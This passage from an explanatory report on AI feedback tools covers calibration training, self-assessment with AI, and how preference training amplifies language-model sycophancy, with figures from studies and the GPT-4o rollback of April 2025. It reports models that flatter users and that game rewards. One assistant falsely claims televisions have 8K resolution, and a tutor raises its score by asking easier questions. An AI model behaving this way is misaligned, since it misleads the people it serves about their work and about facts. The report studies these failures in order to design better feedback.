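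A tool should report both measures because the problems they detect have different remedies. Agents who all guess 20 points too high can learn to subtract 20, much as a simple correction fixed the lenient Tool A in the earlier example. If agents' guesses are unrelated to their results, they need to learn what distinguishes their good calls from their bad ones.

### What improves calibration

Practice with scored predictions improves calibration, at least on the task people practise. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The gain carried over modestly to several related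 tasks but not to two others.

Forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers predict political and economic events and receive Brier scores, offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that about an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. The improvement can't be attributed to scored practice alone, because the training also taught forecasters ways to reason about such questions, such as starting from how often similar events have happened.

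These results suggest that an employer should have people predict the outcomes of their own work rather than answer quiz questions in a training course. Most of the benefit may come early, perhaps from the first batch of scored predictions. An agent who moves from billing to technical support will probably need to start the prediction practice again.

Workers can also become better calibrated without doing better work. The agent who learned to say 70% instead of 90% still resolved seven calls out of ten. Her performance improves only if she acts on her doubts, so the tool has to give her a way to do so.

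### Self-assessment when people work with AI

When workers judge their own performance, they are increasingly judging work done partly by an AI model. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, consulting GPT-4o at least once per problem. The participants scored about 3.5 points more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but slightly less than GPT-4o alone. They overestimated their own scores by about as many points as they had gained.

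The second study repeated the experiment with 452 people, promised a small bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without AI. This doesn't support the title of the university's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, or Koch's review, which also describes the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI. The comparison is imperfect because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. It is still better than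 the first study's comparison with people from an earlier experiment. The second study is the team's own replication, and an independent one would be stronger evidence.

Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated themselves far more than the strongest did. AI narrowed this gap, presumably because it also made their scores more alike. In both groups, people's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct, with an average AUROC of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without (guessing gives 0.5). Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

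GPT-4o solved about 68% of these problems. Current models would presumably solve nearly all of them, so people who copied the answers might no longer overestimate their assisted scores, but they could still badly misjudge what they can do alone.

Other studies also provide little evidence that AI generally worsens calibration. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of a university statistics course, 33% of students who learned without a language model were overconfident about their later unaided performance, compared with 19% of those with unrestricted access to one and 21% of those with guided access. The biology novices were overconfident with or without a model, but somewhat less so with one. A model that flatters its users may have a different effect. People also misjudge the tool itself. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save more time and effort on simple tasks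 than it did, and used it more often than they had predicted.

Feedback on how people use AI can improve how well they perform without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most with an assistant that would give the full answer on request, and then took a test without help. Between exercises, some participants saw how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for the full answer and raised their odds of success on the test by 51%, which would raise a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 69%. Offering points for doing more of the work alone had no clear effect.

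The benefit probably came from getting people to do more of the practice themselves. A feedback tool that also helps with the work could encourage this by telling an agent, "You used the suggested reply on 18 of your last 20 refund calls. Try writing the next one yourself."

### A routine for a feedback tool

A tool can combine these findings in a short routine:

1. *Choose a specific outcome that the tool can check.* "Will this customer contact us again about the same problem within seven days?" is better than "How well did you handle this call?" Zlatan Krizan gives similar advice in a news release from Iowa State University (2014). Very specific criteria leave people less room to define an ability in their own way.
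2. *Ask for the prediction before showing any score or comment.* Koch recommends this order for AI explanations, because it gives people a judgement of their own to compare with the model's. An agent who has already seen a score of 62 can no longer reveal that she expected 85.
3. *Show the outcome next to the prediction as soon as it is known.* If the outcome takes a week, the tool should remind her what the call was about.
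4. *After every 50 to 100 predictions, report the bias and the Brier score.* The tool can also show the Brier score she would have got by stating her average success rate every time. If she can't beat it, she isn't yet telling her calls apart.
5. *Point out what the wrong predictions have in common, and suggest one thing to try.*

Asking about every call would be tedious, but asking about perhaps five a day would produce 100 predictions in a month. Those calls have to be chosen at random, because agents who choose their own may pick the easy ones.

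The employer should keep the predictions out of appraisals and pay, because rewarding accuracy can distort them. The Moscow students earned an extra mark if their prediction was within 3 points of their grade, and they needed 25 to pass the course. In the last exam of the year, many predicted between 21 and 27 so that the extra mark would turn a grade of 24 into a pass. An agent whose bonus depended on calibration could likewise predict failure and then fail on purpose.

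The routine also depends on a correct result. If the tool's scores are too lenient, an agent who predicts them accurately will learn to overrate herself. Recorded outcomes such as repeat calls avoid this problem. Where the work has no such outcomes, the employer needs scores it has tested against an anchor set. For broader goals, employees and their managers often rate progress differently, and the routine can at least reveal the disagreement.

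### Whether accurate bad news discourages people

An agent who thought she resolved 90% of her calls may lose heart when she learns that she resolves 70%. Kluger and DeNisi's results on discouraging feedback and threats to self-esteem make this a reasonable worry. There is also a psychological case for not correcting people who overrate themselves. Zell and Krizan cite research in which people with slightly inflated views of themselves were happier and had more friends, though it isn't clear which caused which.

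More recent evidence is less favourable to illusions. The Varsity's *self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) reports a University of Toronto study that found no relationship between how accurately people judge their abilities and measures such as life satisfaction. This suggests that accuracy neither helps nor harms people much, but life satisfaction is different from motivation at work. Few studies have tested whether correcting an employee's overconfidence makes her work harder or give up.

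Accurate feedback can be good news. In the statistics course, 33% to 42% of the students in each group were underconfident, and workers like them would learn that they are better than they think. Withholding feedback from overconfident workers usually only delays the bad news until an appraisal, when it may cost them a raise and they have had no chance to improve.

Different wording can probably reduce the risk. "You overestimated yourself by 20 points" is about the agent, and Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that it will draw her attention away from the work. A comment on the same ten calls could instead read, "Three of the calls you expected to stay resolved came back. All three customers had mentioned a second problem. Before you close the next call, ask whether there is anything else."

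## Why user approval is a poor target for feedback

A thumbs-up button under every comment lets a developer easily collect plenty of data on what users like, and an employer can choose between two tools by asking staff which they prefer. Both methods favour tools that tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it comes partly from training models on people's approval.

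### How training enlarges a small preference

If people prefer the more flattering of two comments about a sales call 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will give the flattering comment a reward about 0.2 higher, because ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed mathematically what happens when developers train a language model on such rewards. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training.) In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by

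e^(*βr*),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes, which is greater when the penalty for straying from the original model is weaker. If flattering comments always have an advantage of 0.2, a model that originally flattered people in half of its comments will do so after training in a proportion of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2*β*)).

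Although the raters only slightly preferred flattery, the model flatters 55% of people when *β* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

Training would amplify a preference for accuracy in the same way, so the outcome depends on which kind of response receives the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and selected the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement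 had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

The reward models therefore favoured the truth more often than not, at least on questions with a known answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people tend to reward misconceptions they share. If they are right, a feedback tool with a thumbs-up button is especially prone to this bias, since each employee rates a judgement of her own work.

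### How much raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer responses that match their views, using 15,000 comparisons in a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the labels to predict which response people had picked. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to favor truthful responses.

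*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. It used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was in three collections of human choices.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
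| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreeable responses won slightly more often in all three datasets, but often because the user was right. This weakens the simple story that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. But the exceptions matter for feedback. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still preferred the more agreeable response, by 23.4 percentage points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The bias seems to depend heavily on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined only these choices and didn't train a model on them.

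Replacing human raters with a model grader doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for either. They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on 20 such rubrics and others on 20 opposite ones that played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to play them down. The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps.

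The three-point difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce one. Randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. But an employer would likely use a word like "supportive" in the instructions for a coaching tool, so the grader's interpretation of it is worth reading.

### How authorship changes the verdict

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models judge the same work differently depending on what the user says about it. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Then they repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments were often more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

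This kind of bias increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, which fits the amplification account. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. Not all other kinds of sycophancy increased, and some decreased when the researchers used the reward to select responses instead of to train the model.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, and still found an authorship effect. Adding "I wrote" made the feedback more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference (50% would mean no effect). Telling the model to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 64.4%, so some bias remained.

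Information about the user can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, all 14 models they tested inappropriately agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

A feedback tool always assesses somebody's own work, so a developer should keep authorship out of the scoring. The model can score a report against the written standard without the author's name, and ordinary software can add the name and the author's recent trend afterwards. An employer can check whether authorship affects the scores by submitting the same reports with and without "I wrote this".

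### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved the kind of approval data that a feedback tool could collect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and on 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

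According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

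OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update despite the experts' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". An employer that pilots two feedback tools and keeps the one with the higher satisfaction score is running much the same test. It should at least have a few experts read the comments and take their objections seriously.

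OpenAI also noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so complaints can be a good way to find errors even where approval is a poor measure of quality.

### One model with four personalities

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas to compare approval with accuracy directly. They told one to put accuracy first, disagree respectfully and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. Another had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong.

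All four answered about 53% to 54% of ordinary test questions correctly, so the instructions didn't change the model's knowledge. But their accuracy varied greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

Naveed and Fain then ran two experiments with different participants. In one, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. In the other, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice and revised the draft themselves. The assistant was not allowed to rewrite it. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which was which.

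| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | Average gain in email score | Words added to email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 | 8.8 |

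People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first persona found it less respectful and less satisfying than people found the other three. They also trusted it less than people trusted the standard model, so approval did not track accuracy. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the standard model, so a developer could apparently remove much of the sycophancy from the strongest version without users liking it any less.

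People may have disliked the accuracy-first persona's manner more than its disagreement, since its instructions also told it to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. The two measures came from different tasks. Nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one, and the policy questions had no right answer.

Candour alone didn't improve the emails. After adjusting for the first draft, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality between the personas (*p* = 0.959). The accuracy-first group finished 0.03 points above the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. That interval rules out a large benefit, but its upper end is more than half the average gain of 0.30 that people made by revising.

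Several things could explain the null result. All four personas received the same additional instructions to identify problems and check whether the draft met each requirement, so even the flattering ones may have given useful corrections. The emails were easy for many participants, 64% of whom rated their English as advanced. A model graded the drafts with no human graders to check it, and if it bunched its scores together, as other model graders have done, that could have hidden a real difference. The study also had no group that revised without feedback, so the gain of 0.30 might come from revision alone.

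Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that feedback tends to work better when it includes a standard to meet and a next step, which candour alone doesn't provide.

### Confidence and the wish to come back

Other experiments suggest that sycophancy can distort people's judgement while making them like the model more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 people in total. It also reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

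Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which most human judges had found the narrator at fault, then read either a sycophantic response or one that agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in both experiments answered on seven-point scales.

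| Effect of the sycophantic version | Written scenario | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The evidence for "dependence" in the title is what people said after one session about their future use, not a habit that researchers observed over months.

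*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also inflated people's belief that they are better than average, and people enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

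Naveed and Fain's policy discussions produced less dramatic results. People's confidence rose by similar amounts with all four personas, but it fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona and only 3.6% of those with the standard model. Their topics were milder than gun control, which may partly explain the less dramatic results.

These experiments studied personal conflicts and politics, where people have a side to defend, and none measured job performance. An employee who asks a chat coach about a quarrel with a colleague is in much the same position as Cheng and colleagues' participants, so the risk there seems real. It's less certain that flattering comments on a spreadsheet would make an analyst overrate her work, but the inflated self-ratings are a reason to test for it.

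### When ratings and results come apart at work

Customers' approval also doesn't always match results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba for four weeks in early 2024. The company randomly gave about half of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a reply.

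Access to the assistant raised customers' average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimate that the gain would be 0.184 points for an agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

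The assistant drafted replies rather than giving agents feedback, so this case is only an analogy. Faster, more pleasant service also has value, and the assistant may have been able to do little about repeat contacts because agents follow fairly standard procedures for refunds and exchanges. But a firm that judged the assistant by ratings alone would have thought it solved more problems, and would have missed the harm to its best agents unless it looked at them separately.

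Users' opinions of a tool can depend on what they were told about it beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used one of six language models to create an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. A landing page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. People who read the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model, and the gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used, not on the description.

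Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in people's opinions. In the coefficients below, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Predictor | Change in perceived usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

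The top row probably understates how much quality matters. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (about 0.30), though the human raters agreed with one another no better. Scores this noisy hide relationships, but they did distinguish strong models from weak ones. People also naturally think better of a model that beat their expectations, so if an employer surveys staff soon after a vendor's enthusiastic demonstration, the answers may reflect the demonstration more than the tool.

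### Whether people ignore feedback they dislike

A good argument for satisfaction scores is that feedback can't help people who don't read it, and people may stop reading feedback from a tool that annoys them. Kluger and DeNisi describe rejecting the message as one response to feedback, and an employee can reject automated feedback by closing the window.

A feedback tool's average gain is the share of people who act on its comments multiplied by how much those people improve. Suppose half the staff act on blunt comments and improve by 4 points, for an average gain of 2. If 80% act on flattering comments but improve by only 2 points, because the comments understate their mistakes, the average gain is 1.6. With slightly different numbers, the flattering tool would produce the larger gain. A warm tool that kept all the corrections could do better than both. If 80% of staff acted on its comments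 and improved by 4 points, the average gain would be 3.2.

Naveed and Fain's emails are weak evidence against the reply. The people who received accuracy-first feedback added the most words to their drafts, so they evidently didn't ignore it. But only the difference from the mildly sycophantic group was statistically clear, and longer emails were not better. The participants were also paid to finish and had to request feedback at least twice, whereas an employee can stop asking. Nobody asked the participants how satisfied they were, so the study can't show whether the dissatisfied ones revised less.

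A proper test would randomly assign employees to one of four kinds of comment, combining an accurate or inflated assessment with a plain or warm tone. Every comment would propose the same next step. The employer would record how satisfied people were, how many comments they opened, whether they took the step and how well they worked without the tool some months later. The analysis would have to include people who stopped reading the comments, because those who keep reading blunt ones may be unusually keen to improve.

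If the reply is right, the comments people like more should also lead to more reading and better work. Comparing the two warm versions would be the most useful, because it would show whether people need flattery or only courtesy. Until someone runs such a test, a sensible employer would treat falling satisfaction as a warning that staff may soon stop reading, but would not reward a tool for raising satisfaction any further.

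## Training a model to give feedback that improves work

Preference training moves a model towards whatever its developers score highly, so the choice of score largely determines the feedback the tool gives. Developers can score a comment by an expert's opinion, a rubric or what the recipient does next, instead of by thumbs-up ratings. The measures closest to the employer's goal take the longest to collect, and a model can learn to score well on any of these measures without helping anyone.

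### Five training signals

The table starts with the signal furthest from the goal, which is better work without the tool's help.

| Training signal | Data it needs | How long it takes | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's rating | A thumbs-up or score from each reader | Seconds | Flatter the reader |
| Expert's rating of the comment | Experts who read both the work and the comment | Days | Sound thorough |
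| Rubric score | Written criteria and a model grader | Seconds | Satisfy every criterion, useful or not |
| Quality of the next revision | Scores for both drafts | Hours or days | Do the work for the person |
| Later unaided performance | New work done without the tool, and a comparison group | Weeks or months | Coach people only for what the test measures |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A rubric based on evidence about what helps people may be a better guide than an expert's general impression, but a vague rubric won't be. Rubric scores also reflect the model grader's faults, such as leniency and higher marks for confident wording.

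Later unaided performance is the hardest signal to game, but it is very noisy. Suppose scores on individual reports have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one style of comment raises later scores by 3 points more than another. By a common rule of thumb, an employer needs about 16 × (15 / 3)² = 400 people per style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large firm could run that comparison once or twice, but preference training usually takes thousands of comparisons. Most developers will therefore have to train on a faster signal and use later performance to check the result.

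### Three comments on one draft

Suppose an analyst drafts a one-page proposal for new scheduling software, and experts give it 50 out of 100. A model produces three candidate comments:

- *Flattering:* "Excellent proposal, 85 out of 100! Your argument is compelling. You might tidy up the ending."
- *Accurate and specific:* "52 out of 100. Our standard is to give the cost and the yearly saving in the first paragraph. The cost is in the last line and the saving is missing. Work out the saving, then move both figures to the top."
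- *Full rewrite:* "50 out of 100. Here is a version you can send", followed by a complete new proposal.

The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect.

| Signal | Flattering | Accurate and specific | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's rating, out of 5 | **4.6** | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Expert's rating, out of 5 | 2.0 | **4.5** | 3.0 |
| Rubric score, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | **9** |
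| Quality of the next revision | 54 | 68 | **88** |
| Unaided score on a new proposal a month later | 51 | **60** | 52 |

Each comment ranks first on at least one signal. The rewrite ranks first on the rubric because this rubric gives points for finding every fault and supplying the correct solution, and none for leaving the work to the analyst. The employer may reasonably want the rewrite if the proposal is due in an hour, but a tool that always supplies one won't teach the analyst much.

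A reward for training can combine three things:

*R* = *G* − *a*|*Q̂* − *Q*| − *bC*.

*G*, the later improvement, is the person's unaided score on new work minus the average score of similar people who received no comment. *Q̂* is the quality stated in the comment, and *Q* is the quality experts found. *C* is the share of the revised text that came from the tool, from 0 to 1. The weights *a* and *b* set the penalties for a wrong assessment and for doing the person's work. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 10 and an average score of 50 for people who received no comment, the rewards are as follows.

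| | Flattering | Accurate and specific | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later improvement, *G* | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Error in stated quality | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Share written by the tool, *C* | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Reward, *R* | 1 − 7 − 0 = −6 | 10 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 9.1 | 2 − 0 − 9 = −7 |

In this example, *G* alone would pick the same comment. The other terms are still useful because one person's later score is mostly noise, while a developer can measure the error and the copying soon after the revision.

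They matter even more if the developer can't wait a month and uses the improvement in the next draft as *G*. The specific comment then scores 18 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 17.1 and the rewrite scores 38 − 9 = 29. The rewrite scores higher until *b* exceeds 24, so a penalty that works for the one-month measure can be far too weak for the next-draft measure.

A very high penalty could also do harm by training the tool to withhold examples, even though feedback with the correct solution had larger effects in Kluger and DeNisi's data. The penalty should therefore apply to text the person copies, not to a worked example from a different proposal.

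A model could also avoid the accuracy penalty by never stating how good the work is. One remedy is to have a second model read the comment and estimate the score it implies.

### A tutor trained on predicted success

A developer can replace later performance with a prediction of it. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small mathematics tutor this way. At each turn of a tutoring conversation they collected replies from a human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. A student model, which predicts how students respond, estimated the probability *y* that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o gave the reply a score *r* for qualities such as accuracy, finding the mistake, giving a hint and withholding the final answer. The total was

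*s* = *λy* + (1 − *λ*)*r*,

with both parts between 0 and 1 and *λ* = 0.5.

If two replies differed by more than 0.1, they became a training pair, which produced 9,662 pairs. The tutor, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's replies. It then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. For each pair, DPO reduces

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*w* − *l*)))).

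Here *w* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the better reply has become since this stage began, and *l* is the same quantity for the worse reply. The loss falls as *w* − *l* grows. A low *k* lets the model move further from its starting point, and Scarlatos and colleagues needed a low value (0.1) to raise the predicted success.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's rubric score, out of 10 |
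|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama with a detailed prompt | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama trained on human tutors' replies | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's replies | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

The small model matched GPT-4o on the rubric and clearly beat it on predicted success. But the predictions came from the same student model that had supplied the training signal, and no real student used the tutor. Two university students compared the replies in 50 turns and preferred the trained tutor on both measures, but they hardly agreed with each other. The correlation between their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer was 0.06, and the correlation between their rubric scores was 0.15.

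The trained tutor raised the student's predicted success mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student had confused revenue with profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the student model predicted a 59% chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor asked only for $50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance was 84%. Small steps can be good teaching, but they are also the easiest way to raise this score. A workplace tool trained with the same reward might propose next steps that people would have taken anyway. A developer could reduce this problem by rewarding only the improvement over what the student model predicts without the comment.

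### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Another approach keeps the ratings but delays them. People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice.

The main test was a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose between pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. One version of the assistant learned from choices made right after the conversation, and the other from choices made after the simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

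True benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true benefit fell. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people try versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the two ways.

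| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A firm that surveyed customers right after the conversation would have seen almost no difference between these assistants. The result also suggests that training an assistant on simulated people can help real people.

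The gain may not carry over fully to performance feedback, because it is much harder to simulate whether a comment will improve an analyst's next report than whether a television has 8K resolution, which can be looked up in a table. Training on shopping also did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On a standard benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

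An employer can try a version of this without simulation by asking agents to rate a comment two weeks after they receive it, with the results of the calls that followed shown alongside. Agents who can see those results are less likely to rate a comment highly because it flattered them. The ratings still can't replace a comparison group, because some agents will credit the comment for an improvement that was only luck.

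### GUIDE-7B and the accuracy of stated quality

In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to advise on research ideas because they found that ordinary models offered mostly general praise. They used a database of 24,146 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. To make GUIDE-7B, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 evaluations written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They then had the model write 16 pieces of advice on each of 1,000 ideas, trained it on the best piece for each idea, and repeated the cycle.

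The "best" advice was the one with the highest weighted sum of two scores. One measured how many words and phrases it shared with the human reviews. The other measured whether it implied the right rating. A separate program read the advice, together with the paper's abstract and claimed contributions, and gave a probability *p̂* to each rating from 1 to 10. The score was

Σ *p̂*ⱼ*p*ⱼ, over the ratings *j* = 1 to 10,

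where *p*ⱼ is the slightly smoothed share of human reviewers who gave rating *j*. This is close to the accuracy term in the reward above, and it works even when the advice doesn't state a number. However, the program could infer much of the rating from the abstract, so the advice itself may have had little influence on this score.

The formula also rewards overconfidence. If 60% of reviewers gave a 5 and 40% gave a 6, a forecast of those shares scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but a forecast that assigns 100% to a 5 scores 0.6. A developer who wants the tool to report uncertainty accurately should use the Brier score.

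Liu and colleagues tested GUIDE-7B on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 31.9%. Of the 30% of papers that GUIDE-7B ranked highest, 51.3% had been accepted. The same figure was 50.2% for DeepSeek-R1's top 30%, 48.6% for QwQ-32B's and 47.7% for GPT-4o-mini's. GUIDE-7B's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is about three papers out of 300, which is a small gain in accuracy, though impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters.

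These figures also depend only on the order of the papers, so they would not show leniency like Tool A's. Liu and colleagues set out to reduce excessive praise, but the comparison with other models is not evidence that they did. To test that, a developer would compare the mean bias of the ratings implied by the advice before and after training.

### How far prompts and expert examples go

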